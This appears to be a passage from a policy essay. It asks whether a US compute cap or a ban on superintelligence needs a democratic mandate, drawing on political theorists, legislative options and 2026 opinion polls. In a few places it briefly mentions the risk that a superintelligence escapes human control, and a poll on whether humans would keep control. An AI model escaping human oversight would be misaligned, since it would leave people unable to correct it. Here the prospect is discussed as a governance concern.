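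Politicians have trouble keeping promises in nearly every field, though, so this reason alone would justify handing almost everything to officials. Tucker would therefore insulate an agency from elected politicians only if the public broadly agrees on the agency's purpose and the job involves no big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses. The legislature should set a clear objective after public debate, so that outsiders can tell whether the agency is meeting it, and must remain able to change or abolish the arrangement. The agency should publish how it means to use its discretion and should not restrict people's freedom more than the objective requires. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he says that nobody seriously campaigns for more financial crises, but that Americans are too divided over environmental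 policy to take it out of politicians' hands.

A compute cap fits some of these conditions well. It has an obvious commitment problem, because every delayed product and poor growth figure would bring pressure to raise the limit. People agree that AI should not kill them at least as firmly as they agree that banks should not collapse, but this doesn't settle what they would give up for safety. Caps of 10^24 and 10^27 operations serve the same purpose, but the lower one would require giving up far more.

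Tucker wants elected politicians to decide, or at least approve, how resilient the financial system should be, and regulators to turn that into rules for particular banks. Similarly, a legislature could decide how much risk from AI to tolerate and at what cost, and an agency could turn that decision into a cap on the number of operations, which it could revise. The agency would still have to show that nothing milder would work. Tucker doubts that independent regulators should impose blanket limits on how much people may borrow against their homes or incomes, because less intrusive methods exist. AI companies would make the same objection to a cap and point to testing and licensing.

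Delegation also requires a legislature that can follow what its agents are doing. Rost (2026) asks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* whether a superintelligent system could legitimately govern people, and observes that ordinary delegation works because those who hand over power can monitor its use, assess it and take it back. A compute cap meets this requirement fairly well because, as Aguirre argues, a limit on computing is easier to verify than a judgement about what a model can do.

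### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different defence of officials who act first. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he compares citizens to both authors and editors of government decisions. As authors, they act together to elect representatives who compete to find policies that would serve the public, which reduces the chance that government overlooks a good policy. As editors, they later challenge particular decisions, individually or in groups. These challenges make government less likely to adopt a bad policy because a majority is exploiting a minority or because well-connected insiders have hidden their influence.

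Pettit thinks citizens control government whenever they are able to object and officials know that they might. In the same way, an editor has some control even over an article she doesn't change, because the writer knew she could step in and wrote accordingly. On this account, a government may act while most people are unaware, as long as they can find out what it did and have a realistic chance of changing it.

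Pettit also explains why he would not put every such decision to a public vote. Majorities can contradict themselves even when each voter is consistent. To apply his abstract example to AI, suppose Ann thinks advanced AI is seriously dangerous, but that even a serious danger wouldn't justify a moratorium. Ben thinks a serious danger would justify one, but that AI isn't seriously dangerous. Cara thinks AI is seriously dangerous and that the danger justifies a moratorium. If the three vote on each question separately, two-to-one majorities decide that AI is seriously dangerous, that a serious danger justifies a moratorium, and that there should be no moratorium. Nobody can argue with that result, because there is no reasoning behind it to attack. A legislature or an agency can at least be pressed to make its decisions consistent. This is an argument against governing by regular referendum,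 not against a single national vote on a moratorium, since Pettit accepts occasional referendums.

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit goes further, arguing that some decisions are more democratic when politicians do not control them directly. One of his examples is criminal sentencing. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a crime committed by Willie Horton, a prisoner on leave under a state programme. Massachusetts had lighter sentences and lower crime than many other states, but voters gave the vivid case more weight than the statistics. Pettit would have a commission set sentencing guidelines, though Parliament or Congress could still overrule it. He would also have governments consult the public before they decide, so that people need not rely on appeals afterwards. A frightening AI accident could sway voters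 as the Horton case did, and a cap that Congress passed the following month might target the wrong thing.

All this depends on people sharing some sense of which considerations count, being able to see what government is doing and why, and trusting the courts or tribunals that hear their objections. Almost everyone would agree that safety and prosperity count in an argument about AI. Openness would be harder to achieve, because some of the evidence for a cap might be company secrets or details that would help someone build a weapon. Trust would be harder too, since judges would have to choose between experts who disagree widely about the size of the risk.

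Contesting a decision afterwards is also useless if the decision can't be undone. Sterre van Buuren shows this for nuclear weapons in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), which asks whether citizens can control nuclear policy by agreeing to it beforehand or by holding leaders to account later. Van Buuren thinks much of the secrecy and concentration of power could go if states changed their ideas about strategy, but nobody can reverse a launch. A compute cap is much easier to correct. A court can strike it down, Congress can repeal it, and companies can start training again, although they won't get back the lost years, and neither will patients who needed a treatment that faster AI might have found. A superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody able to correct anything. This difference is the strongest argument for acting early, at least with reversible measures. A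 law ordering the destruction of chips would be harder to reverse.

### Can good results give a right to rule?

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, developed the distinction behind output legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Government *by* the people has authority because its decisions come from citizens' own preferences. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) explains why government *for* the people could also create a duty to obey. When a government solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot, it gives people more control over their common fate.

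If campaigners describe the AI race correctly, it is a problem of this kind. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and no company can make the others stop. A government that caps all of them would then give citizens, including those who have never heard of the race, a kind of control they cannot get any other way.

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), Scharpf argues that success in either results or democratic accountability cannot fully make up for failure in the other. He also argues that policies which interfere seriously with life, liberty or property, or with people's deepest values, need a stronger justification than policies that few people mind. For decades the European Union managed with little public involvement, mostly because it dealt with matters such as product standards. Its legitimacy became controversial as it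 moved into matters that people cared about more. A disclosure rule for AI companies is closer to product standards, while a compute cap is closer to the policies that made the EU's legitimacy controversial.

A government that relies on results can lose public confidence quickly when they are bad, as the euro crisis showed. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that trust in the EU fell from 57% to 33% between September 2007 and the end of 2012, while distrust rose from 32% to 57%. These figures measure perceived legitimacy, so they can't show whether the EU had lost any right to decide.

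Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, thinks the two halves of Lincoln's phrase leave something out. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), she adds "throughput", the quality of the process that links the public's wishes to the policy's results, including whether it is open, accountable and willing to consult. Officials who act ahead of the public have the most control over this part. They can publish their evidence and answer critics, even though they cannot make people care about compute.

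### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl, a leading democratic theorist, worried about expert control of nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes him in 1953 as calling it plain fact that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy. In his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* and a lecture drawn from it, *Las armas nucleares* (1985), he argued against *guardianship*, the idea that a small, specially qualified group should govern because it knows best. He chose nuclear weapons because the case for guardianship is strongest there, since the subject is extremely technical and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people.

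Dahl distinguished technical competence, which he called instrumental, from moral competence. A weapons scientist can know what a warhead does to a city without knowing whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to deter an attack, whether it should retaliate once its own cities are gone, or when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think the officials who made nuclear policy were better at such questions than other people, and he suspected that their work might dull their moral sense.

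Dahl was not much more impressed by the specialists' technical record. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder, and both happened. By the time Dahl wrote, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. He also noted that in 1982 the American air defence command's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply. He argued that specialists know one thing well, but that policies also rest on assumptions about how the world usually behaves, which nobody specializes in.

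Dahl's most original argument concerns risk. He borrows an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a disease threatens 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain. Another would have a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme, but most switch when the same options are worded differently. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. Dahl then imagines two nuclear strategies. One has a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war came it would kill almost every American. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. He says there is no expert answer to that choice, and that experts lose their advantage altogether when the odds are unknown.

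His distinction between kinds of competence applies to AI almost unchanged. One researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and want a cap because no company should impose even that risk on everyone else. A colleague might put it at 10% and oppose a cap because she expects AI to cure most diseases and thinks the risk is worth taking. Their different estimates don't explain their disagreement over policy, and further research might bring them to the same estimate without resolving it.

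The technical part is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Physicists agreed about what a warhead would do, and experts mostly disagreed about how governments would behave. AI researchers disagree about the danger itself. Their forecasts can also depend on how a question is worded. In an earlier survey cited in Rost's paper, researchers' median date for AI that matches humans at most tasks ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s, depending on the wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was 2047. These are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and estimates of how dangerous it will be are surely no firmer. An official who wants to defer to AI experts first has to choose which ones, and she can't settle that choice by appealing to their expertise.

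Still, disagreement among experts doesn't make the public's estimate any better, and it doesn't justify leaving AI alone. Dahl shows that experts have no special right to decide, but not that elected officials must wait for the public. He distinguishes guardianship from delegation. Officials can abuse delegated power, but the people can take it back. Guardians would hold power permanently, and only revolution could remove them. A compute cap that Congress can repeal is therefore not guardianship, even if many experts recommended it.

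Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is probably true, but Estlund's objection still applies, since reasonable people disagree about who those people are. Dahl's claim that democracies learn from their mistakes is a harder problem for him, because a country can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone in it. This was already true of nuclear war, and he doesn't answer it in his lecture, although he could fairly say that guardians would make mistakes just as large, with nobody outside to correct them.

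### A test for acting early

These writers disagree on many points, but together they suggest four questions to ask about officials who adopt a drastic measure before the public has made up its mind.

1. **Lawful delegation.** Did elected representatives knowingly give these officials the power to take this kind of decision, and can they take it back?
2. **Public reasons.** Have the officials published their reasons, in terms that opponents would accept as relevant even if they disagree with the conclusion?
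3. **Room to contest.** Can the people affected object before the decision and challenge it afterwards, in front of someone independent who can change it?
4. **Later electoral accountability.** Can voters tell who was responsible, and remove them while the measure can still be reversed?

Scharpf's point about serious interests means mediocre answers can be enough to justify a disclosure rule but not a compute cap. His point about substitution means even a perfect answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another.

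What the public thinks also affects which question matters most. If people are unaware, published reasons matter most, because without them people will stay unaware. If people are undecided, they need a real opportunity to object before the decision is made. If they are opposed, Tucker's condition of settled public agreement rules out action by an insulated agency, and only elected politicians who will soon face an election have a good claim to act.

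### One compute cap adopted in three ways

Suppose the United States bans training any model with more than 10^27 operations, and most Americans have never heard of the idea. The cases below differ only in how the rule is adopted. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the legitimacy of AI governance as strong, adequate, strained or failing, which is a useful scale for comparing them. An arrangement is "strong" if a deliberative legislature authorised it and officials justify it in public, and "strained" if its democratic basis is disputed or its public reasoning has large gaps.

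**An agency acts under existing law.** For example, the Commerce Department might interpret its authority under an old national security statute as permission to cap AI training. American law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the serious ones, and a court can throw out a rule that the agency hasn't properly explained. So the department would do well at giving public reasons and letting people contest the rule.

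It would do badly on delegation, because Congress never considered a compute cap when it passed the statute. Van Buuren makes a similar point about nuclear weapons: legislators who approve the budget for an arsenal have not consented to any particular use of it. The Supreme Court might well agree. In 2022 it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to push power generation away from coal, because Congress hadn't clearly authorised such an important decision. Voters could hold the department's head accountable only indirectly, by punishing the president who made the appointment. This case fits the scale's description of "strained" legitimacy, mainly because its democratic basis would be in dispute from the first day.

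**The president issues an executive order.** Voters elected the president and would know whom to blame. But an order has to rest on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has granted, so it raises the same doubts about delegation as the agency's rule. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report on their largest training runs, and a prohibition would stretch that law much further.

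An order also does worse at giving the public reasons and a chance to contest the decision. Agencies have to invite and answer comments, but a president doesn't, and can sign an order the day after the public first hears of it. Companies could sue afterwards, but Congress would probably have to override a veto to undo the order. A successor can cancel it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's, which is bad for anyone who wants the cap to last but good for voters who want to correct a mistake. Those voters may have to vote against the president's party instead, since a second-term president can't run again. Without a genuine emergency, which might excuse these failings, an order is the weakest of the three methods.

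If Congress put the cap on page 900 of a spending bill and hardly anyone noticed, nobody could complain about delegation, because the people's elected representatives would have made the decision themselves. A court could overturn it only if it broke the Constitution. Burke's theory seems to cover this case exactly.

But Burke defended members who had listened to a debate, and here there was none. Nobody held a hearing, many members may not have read the page, and the public received no reasons. Accountability would also be poor despite the recorded vote, because every member could tell angry constituents that she had voted to keep the government open. The cap would be very hard to remove, since, as Tucker remarks, American laws are difficult to pass and, once passed, difficult to change or repeal. So the method with the best legal authority would leave opponents the least room to contest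 the result. Its legitimacy is somewhere between adequate and strained, depending on how much weight one gives to the missing debate.

Congress could repair most of this without waiting for a mass movement or a referendum. It could pass the cap as a separate bill after public hearings, state how much risk it was trying to prevent and what it was willing to give up, and have an agency set and revise the number through open rulemaking. It could also make the law expire after a few years unless a later Congress renewed it. A cap adopted this way would pass all four parts of the test even if most people still had no opinion about it, though it would not have a public mandate.

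The hard part would be getting members of Congress to say how much risk they would accept. Tucker thinks Congress has strong incentives to hand power to officials without setting clear goals, because members can then avoid the difficult choices and the blame for them.

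## Do the companies building advanced AI need a mandate too?

Congress has never voted on whether anyone may build superintelligence, and no law prohibits companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from trying. Campaigners who are told they need the public's permission for a ban have started to ask who gave the companies permission to build it.

### A mandate to build

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, as a supporter. More than 133,000 people had signed when Rost wrote about it in April 2026. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely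 and controllably, and "strong public buy-in."

The Statement makes public buy-in a condition for ending this prohibition but sets no condition for starting it, so a government could impose the ban without asking anybody and still be doing what the signatories want. People who say that drastic measures need a mandate hold something close to the reverse, that the public must agree before the ban begins. Someone could believe both, but neither follows from the other.

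The two rules mostly agree when the public has made up its mind. If people clearly want superintelligence, neither rule gives a government grounds to keep banning it for lack of support, and if they clearly don't, both let it impose a ban. The rules give different results when most people are undecided or have never thought about it. In that case, the companies have to wait if building needs a mandate, but can carry on if banning needs one.

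Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, denies that it is a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), quotes him describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. That fairly describes the condition about scientific consensus, which resembles the requirement that drug companies show a medicine is safe before they sell it. But Russell's description leaves out the condition about public buy-in, which regulators do not require for a new medicine.

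Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, relies heavily on this argument. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he says in the press release. He cites a poll, which the institute published with the Statement, as humanity's answer.

### Risk without consent

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argue that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs democratic permission. They define AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human, and reason that it could change economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention. In a democracy, the people are sovereign and govern together as equals. AGI is not inevitable, they say, so building it is a choice, and a few people at a few companies are now making that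 choice for everyone. They call this "self-evidently undemocratic". Most public debate has been about guardrails, meaning rules for building AGI safely, but Lazar and Pascal want a "democratic greenlight" first.

They would not require a referendum for this, since they accept that people can govern through their representatives, but they would require more than proof of safety. If AGI is better than people at most tasks, it will probably be better at governing too, and they expect societies to hand it first the enforcement of rules, then the choice of which problems to work on, and eventually the setting of priorities. Democracy could end this way without anyone losing control of a machine. This is a good reason for the Statement to ask for public buy-in separately from scientific consensus.

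Essays published in 2026 make the complaint more bluntly. Daily Maverick quotes Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, saying that six people are deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are writing the rules of a new constitution without citizens' input. An essay in Common Dreams objects that the leading companies are not democratic institutions and could reorganise work and political power. These worries are reasonable, but they would apply to many businesses, including those that introduced supermarkets and smartphones without a public vote.

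A company that trains a model doesn't order anyone to do anything, so calling its decision undemocratic isn't enough either. The argument needs a further principle, such as that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their agreement. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) supports this with an analogy. If the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto announced a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would rush to arrest him, whatever the fertiliser's benefits. The leaders of AI companies say similar things about their own products. Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at about 25%, though Truthdig presents this as the chance that AI kills everyone.

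The principle needs a threshold, because every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death. That risk is tiny, and drivers impose it under traffic laws passed by elected legislators. AI developers impose a risk that several of them consider large, and no legislature has said how much risk they may impose.

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made the consent argument in 2016. He told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up the elections. Truthdig says he was lying. An abandoned plan doesn't prove that, and he evidently thought outsiders deserved a say.

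Companies have consulted the public in smaller ways since then. OpenAI, for instance, funded experiments in public input but kept the final decisions for itself. Lazar and Pascal reply that a company that invites input still controls the agenda and chooses where input is welcome, and that the billions invested in it will determine the rest. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that company heads may be better placed than elected leaders to run a worldwide deliberation, with AI models drafting a constitution for AI that most people could accept. It concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, but points out that constitutions we now respect began by excluding many people. Even so, the companies would be running the process that determines whether they may continue building advanced AI.

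The best-known academic work on small groups deciding for humanity, Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), criticises the field that studies human extinction rather than AI companies. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field's dominant approach rests on three uncommon beliefs: that there is value in moving beyond human biology, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They called it "undemocratic and philosophically tenuous" to tie a subject that affects everyone to the beliefs of a powerful minority. Under the field's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who agrees will think a permanent ban on superintelligence would be a disaster, while many other people might hardly mind.

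Using Cremer and Kemp's argument against AI developers extends it, since they were not writing about whether companies may build AI. The extension is natural if Truthdig is right that Altman and Amodei share much of the field's outlook, and in their 2024 version Cremer and Kemp add that the field's approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to existential risk. But the argument also counts against campaigners. Many people who want to stop superintelligence came out of the same field, and one of the paper's main criticisms is that the field's outlook encourages exceptional and dangerous measures to prevent catastrophe.

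### Inventions and public votes

The most common reply is that free societies don't put inventions to a vote. When Mowshowitz defended the Statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), one reader asked whether any technology had ever met its conditions. The reader thought every technology from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones had set off a moral panic.

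This has some force, because people often come to accept a technology by living with it. Many Americans disapproved of in vitro fertilisation before the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, and opinion warmed once people could see healthy children. A rule requiring approval beforehand might have prevented the births that changed people's minds. This kind of learning is hard to apply to superintelligence, however, because the worry is that people could not recover from the first bad experience.

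Societies require advance permission for some dangerous things, including new medicines, passenger aircraft and nuclear reactors. Regulators grant it based on evidence, so ordinary practice supports the Statement's demand for safety much better than its demand for public buy-in. But the regulators got their power to approve these things from legislatures. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under government control, and in 1954 it voted to let private companies own reactors if they had a licence. That was roughly the kind of democratic greenlight Lazar and Pascal want, and it happened without a referendum or a mass movement.

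### Allowing and forbidding

Defenders of the companies can also say that allowing an activity is different from banning it. Enforcing the Sanders–Casar bill would send people to prison, while leaving AI developers alone threatens nobody. Governments must justify coercion, but on the usual liberal view they don't have to justify leaving people alone.

That doesn't settle the matter, because leaving developers alone can still put other people at risk. If the police know that a landlord is storing dynamite in the cellar of an occupied block of flats and do nothing, they haven't coerced anyone, but the tenants would be right to say that the police had chosen the landlord's freedom over their safety. The American government is also actively involved in AI. In 2025, for instance, the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

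The difference between allowing and forbidding may still raise the standard of proof for a ban. Everyone agrees about what dynamite does, but experts disagree about whether a given training run could kill anyone. A state that forces people to stop on a disputed estimate has more to prove than a state that waits, because the harm done by stopping them is certain. Even so, the difference does not show that the public should have no say in whether the risk is acceptable.

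Truthdig's fertiliser example is awkward for campaigners who stress mandates. The police wouldn't need special authorisation from voters to arrest the man in Toronto, because protecting people from reckless danger is part of a government's job. If building superintelligence is similarly reckless, a government could stop the companies under its existing authority. The stronger the argument that developers are wronging everyone, the less a ban seems to depend on a public mandate.

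### Who may end a halt?

A condition for lifting a ban can work as a permanent veto. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Fifty years later the federal government still has not approved one, and the state has licensed no new plant. Wisconsin adopted a similar law in 1983 but repealed it in 2016. Legislators can remove such conditions, though a treaty would be harder to undo than a state law.

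The Statement is vaguer than California's law. Its one-sentence demand doesn't specify which public must buy in, how to measure that buy-in or how strong it must be. If the bar were two thirds, a little over a third of voters could block superintelligence indefinitely, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, told supporters that he would have kept quiet if they had simply said never to build it. He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he couldn't see how existing research would continue in the meantime. He also thought that only a world body with almost unchecked power could enforce such a rule. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of a petition, but a law would have to define its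 terms, and the definitions would determine whether the ban could ever end.

Two years earlier, Colbourn (2023), in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, had called for a worldwide halt until either nearly all experts agreed that it was safe to continue or the world gave a democratic mandate to resume, ideally by global referendum. He thought AGI would probably kill everyone, but said his argument held even at a 10% chance, which he equated to about a billion expected deaths. Plenty of people in AI would play Russian roulette for a chance of utopia, he wrote, but "it's outrageous to force this on the whole world without a democratic mandate".

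Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher posting in a personal capacity, objected that such a condition was practically unachievable and would be wrong even if it could be met. "I don't actually trust the global median voter" to judge whether it is safe to build larger models, he wrote, and he preferred "rigorous technical standards" to "nebulous democratic standards". He still took the danger seriously, and in a comment on Colbourn's post he put the chance of doom at around 80%.

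Hubinger wanted governments to enforce what companies call responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, a company states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it must be able to show before it goes further. If its model reaches one of those points, the company stops until it can show that it understands the model well enough. Rivals that catch up face the same requirement. Hubinger thought this was the right way to pause, so he and Colbourn disagreed mainly about how a pause should end. Colbourn thought the policies were deeply flawed and served the companies' wish to carry on as usual. He also replied that by consensus on safety he had meant consensus among experts, and that he expected the public to tolerate less risk than the experts would.

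Hubinger's objection holds for the factual question of whether a model is safe, because a referendum is a poor way to answer it. But a technical standard also has to target some level of risk, and Pitkin and Dahl would not leave that kind of choice to experts alone.

The objection is also stronger against Colbourn's proposal than against the Statement. Colbourn joined his conditions with "or", so a majority could restart development while experts still put the risk of extinction at 10%, forcing that risk on the minority. The Statement joins its conditions with "and", so voters could refuse to go ahead but could not overrule scientific advice that superintelligence is unsafe. This protects people better from a reckless majority, but it also makes a permanent veto more likely, because either voters or scientists can block development.

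A commenter called riceissa questioned whether campaigners were being honest about how long a halt might last. Colbourn had written that "we" could still have nice things without AGI, only a little later. riceissa thought safe superintelligence might take far longer than a lifetime, possibly millions of years, so people who accepted the delay would die without seeing the benefits, and many of them might prefer to gamble. Colbourn suggested pausing for a few years or a decade to begin with. Millions of years is an extreme guess, but the objection also applies to much shorter periods, because people who vote for a pause they expect to last five years haven't authorised one that lasts fifty.

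### Two missing mandates

Trump's win in 2024 was no more a mandate to build superintelligence than a vote on data centres is a mandate to ban it. The companies might claim that voters authorised them by electing Trump, since the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development. But AI hardly figured in that election, and the platform didn't mention superintelligence.

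So the companies' freedom to build rests on legislators not having acted. That is a weaker basis than the 1954 vote gave reactor owners, because no member of Congress has had to defend a decision to accept the risk. Legislators' inaction also weakens the familiar defence of the status quo that campaigners for a ban want to overrule a choice by society, since society hasn't made that choice.

The public's lack of consent to superintelligence doesn't by itself justify a government ban, because people haven't consented to a ban either. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out both building superintelligence and banning it, since some people will never accept the risk of extinction and some patients will never accept the loss of a treatment that AI might have found. A majority could authorise either course, but only if it were asked. A government that decided the companies' present freedom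 to build was indefensible could also replace it with licensing, compulsory testing or a cap instead of a ban.

Neither side has a mandate, but there is a case for making the companies wait, since a halt is easier to undo than a superintelligence. The case depends on the danger being serious, which many opponents of a ban deny, and it weakens as the halt gets longer. Congress would have to weigh these arguments in public if it took up the Sanders–Casar bill in the new session. If members then rejected the bill after open hearings, the companies would have better authority to build than they have now.

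## Do polls and votes already amount to a mandate?

Campaigners for a ban can object that it hardly matters whether Congress has voted, because the results of years of public polling on AI lean heavily their way. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns also turned against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

### What pollsters asked

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% held this view in late September, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, and Fox News'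 *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports six in ten among registered voters.

Between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that many of his colleagues feared AI could kill everyone by 2030. The share hardly changed, so most people probably held this view before Washington took much interest.

But people who think AI is developing too fast may want quite different things done about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A cap on training new models might not help him, since companies could keep improving the trucks.

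The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about government instead. In its summer survey, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 39% of the same people expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. So more than a quarter of them thought the government had done too little but did not expect AI's effect to be negative.

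A few pollsters have asked about superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute published a poll with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and campaigners often cite its figure of 64%. That figure combines people who thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever build it. Both groups oppose building it now, but they would disagree about whether a ban should ever end.

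In September 2026, a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress found that 68% supported the Sanders–Casar proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans, according to Common Dreams. At the end of that month, a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found a smaller majority, 58%, opposed to companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the same poll, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

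| Pollster | When | Sample | What it asked about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | The pace of AI's advance | 63% too quickly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 68% too little |
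| Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban | Autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

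### Why an opinion is not yet a mandate

A public mandate authorises a specific course of action. People who answer a poll know that nothing will happen as a direct result, and they may never have thought about the subject before being asked.

Sanders and Casar announced their proposal on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Data for Progress published its poll results the following week, before the sponsors had introduced the bill, so respondents were judging a short description. As Common Dreams reports it, that description combined the pause and the ban, so respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. It did not mention prison sentences or the chance that the bill would outlaw existing systems.

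People will often give an opinion on a law they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an answer, although no such act existed. Banning superintelligence is much easier to understand than a made-up law, so it would be unfair to dismiss the 68% for this reason, but the result is better evidence of what people think about the idea than of what they think about the bill.

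Wording also changes the size of a majority. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause, YouGov mentioned the letter and its prominent signatories in its questions and found between 58% and 61% in favour of a pause. The research group Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Supporters outnumbered opponents with either wording.

Pollsters have disagreed about whether more people support or oppose data centres. In Annenberg's spring survey, 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found 37% in favour and 28% against. Opposition was growing quickly in 2026, so the dates of the two polls may explain part of the gap.

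Politico also found that support for a local data centre fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the respondent's monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. This helped the campaigners because the extra expense came from the data centre. A pause would have drawbacks too, and there is no reason to think people would ignore them. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research, by far the most hopeful answer in the survey. A fair test of support for a pause would tell a random half of respondents that it might delay new treatments by several years, then compare their answers with those of the other half.

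Opponents of a pause more often point to China, but the evidence on this point is more favorable to campaigners. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China. In October, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that voters in those two states also put safety ahead of winning the AI race.

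Still, it is easy to agree that AI development should be careful. A voter could choose careful development in the Fox poll and also oppose a moratorium. Neither Fox nor AP-NORC asked what people would think if the United States stopped and China did not, the situation that worries opponents most.

A mandate also has to be given to somebody, and many people who want AI slowed down evidently doubt the institutions that would have to do it. The Sanders–Casar bill would put a new federal department in charge, but 63% of voters in the Fox News survey lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with AI, more than trusted either one. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and a third were not sure.

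### How much voters care

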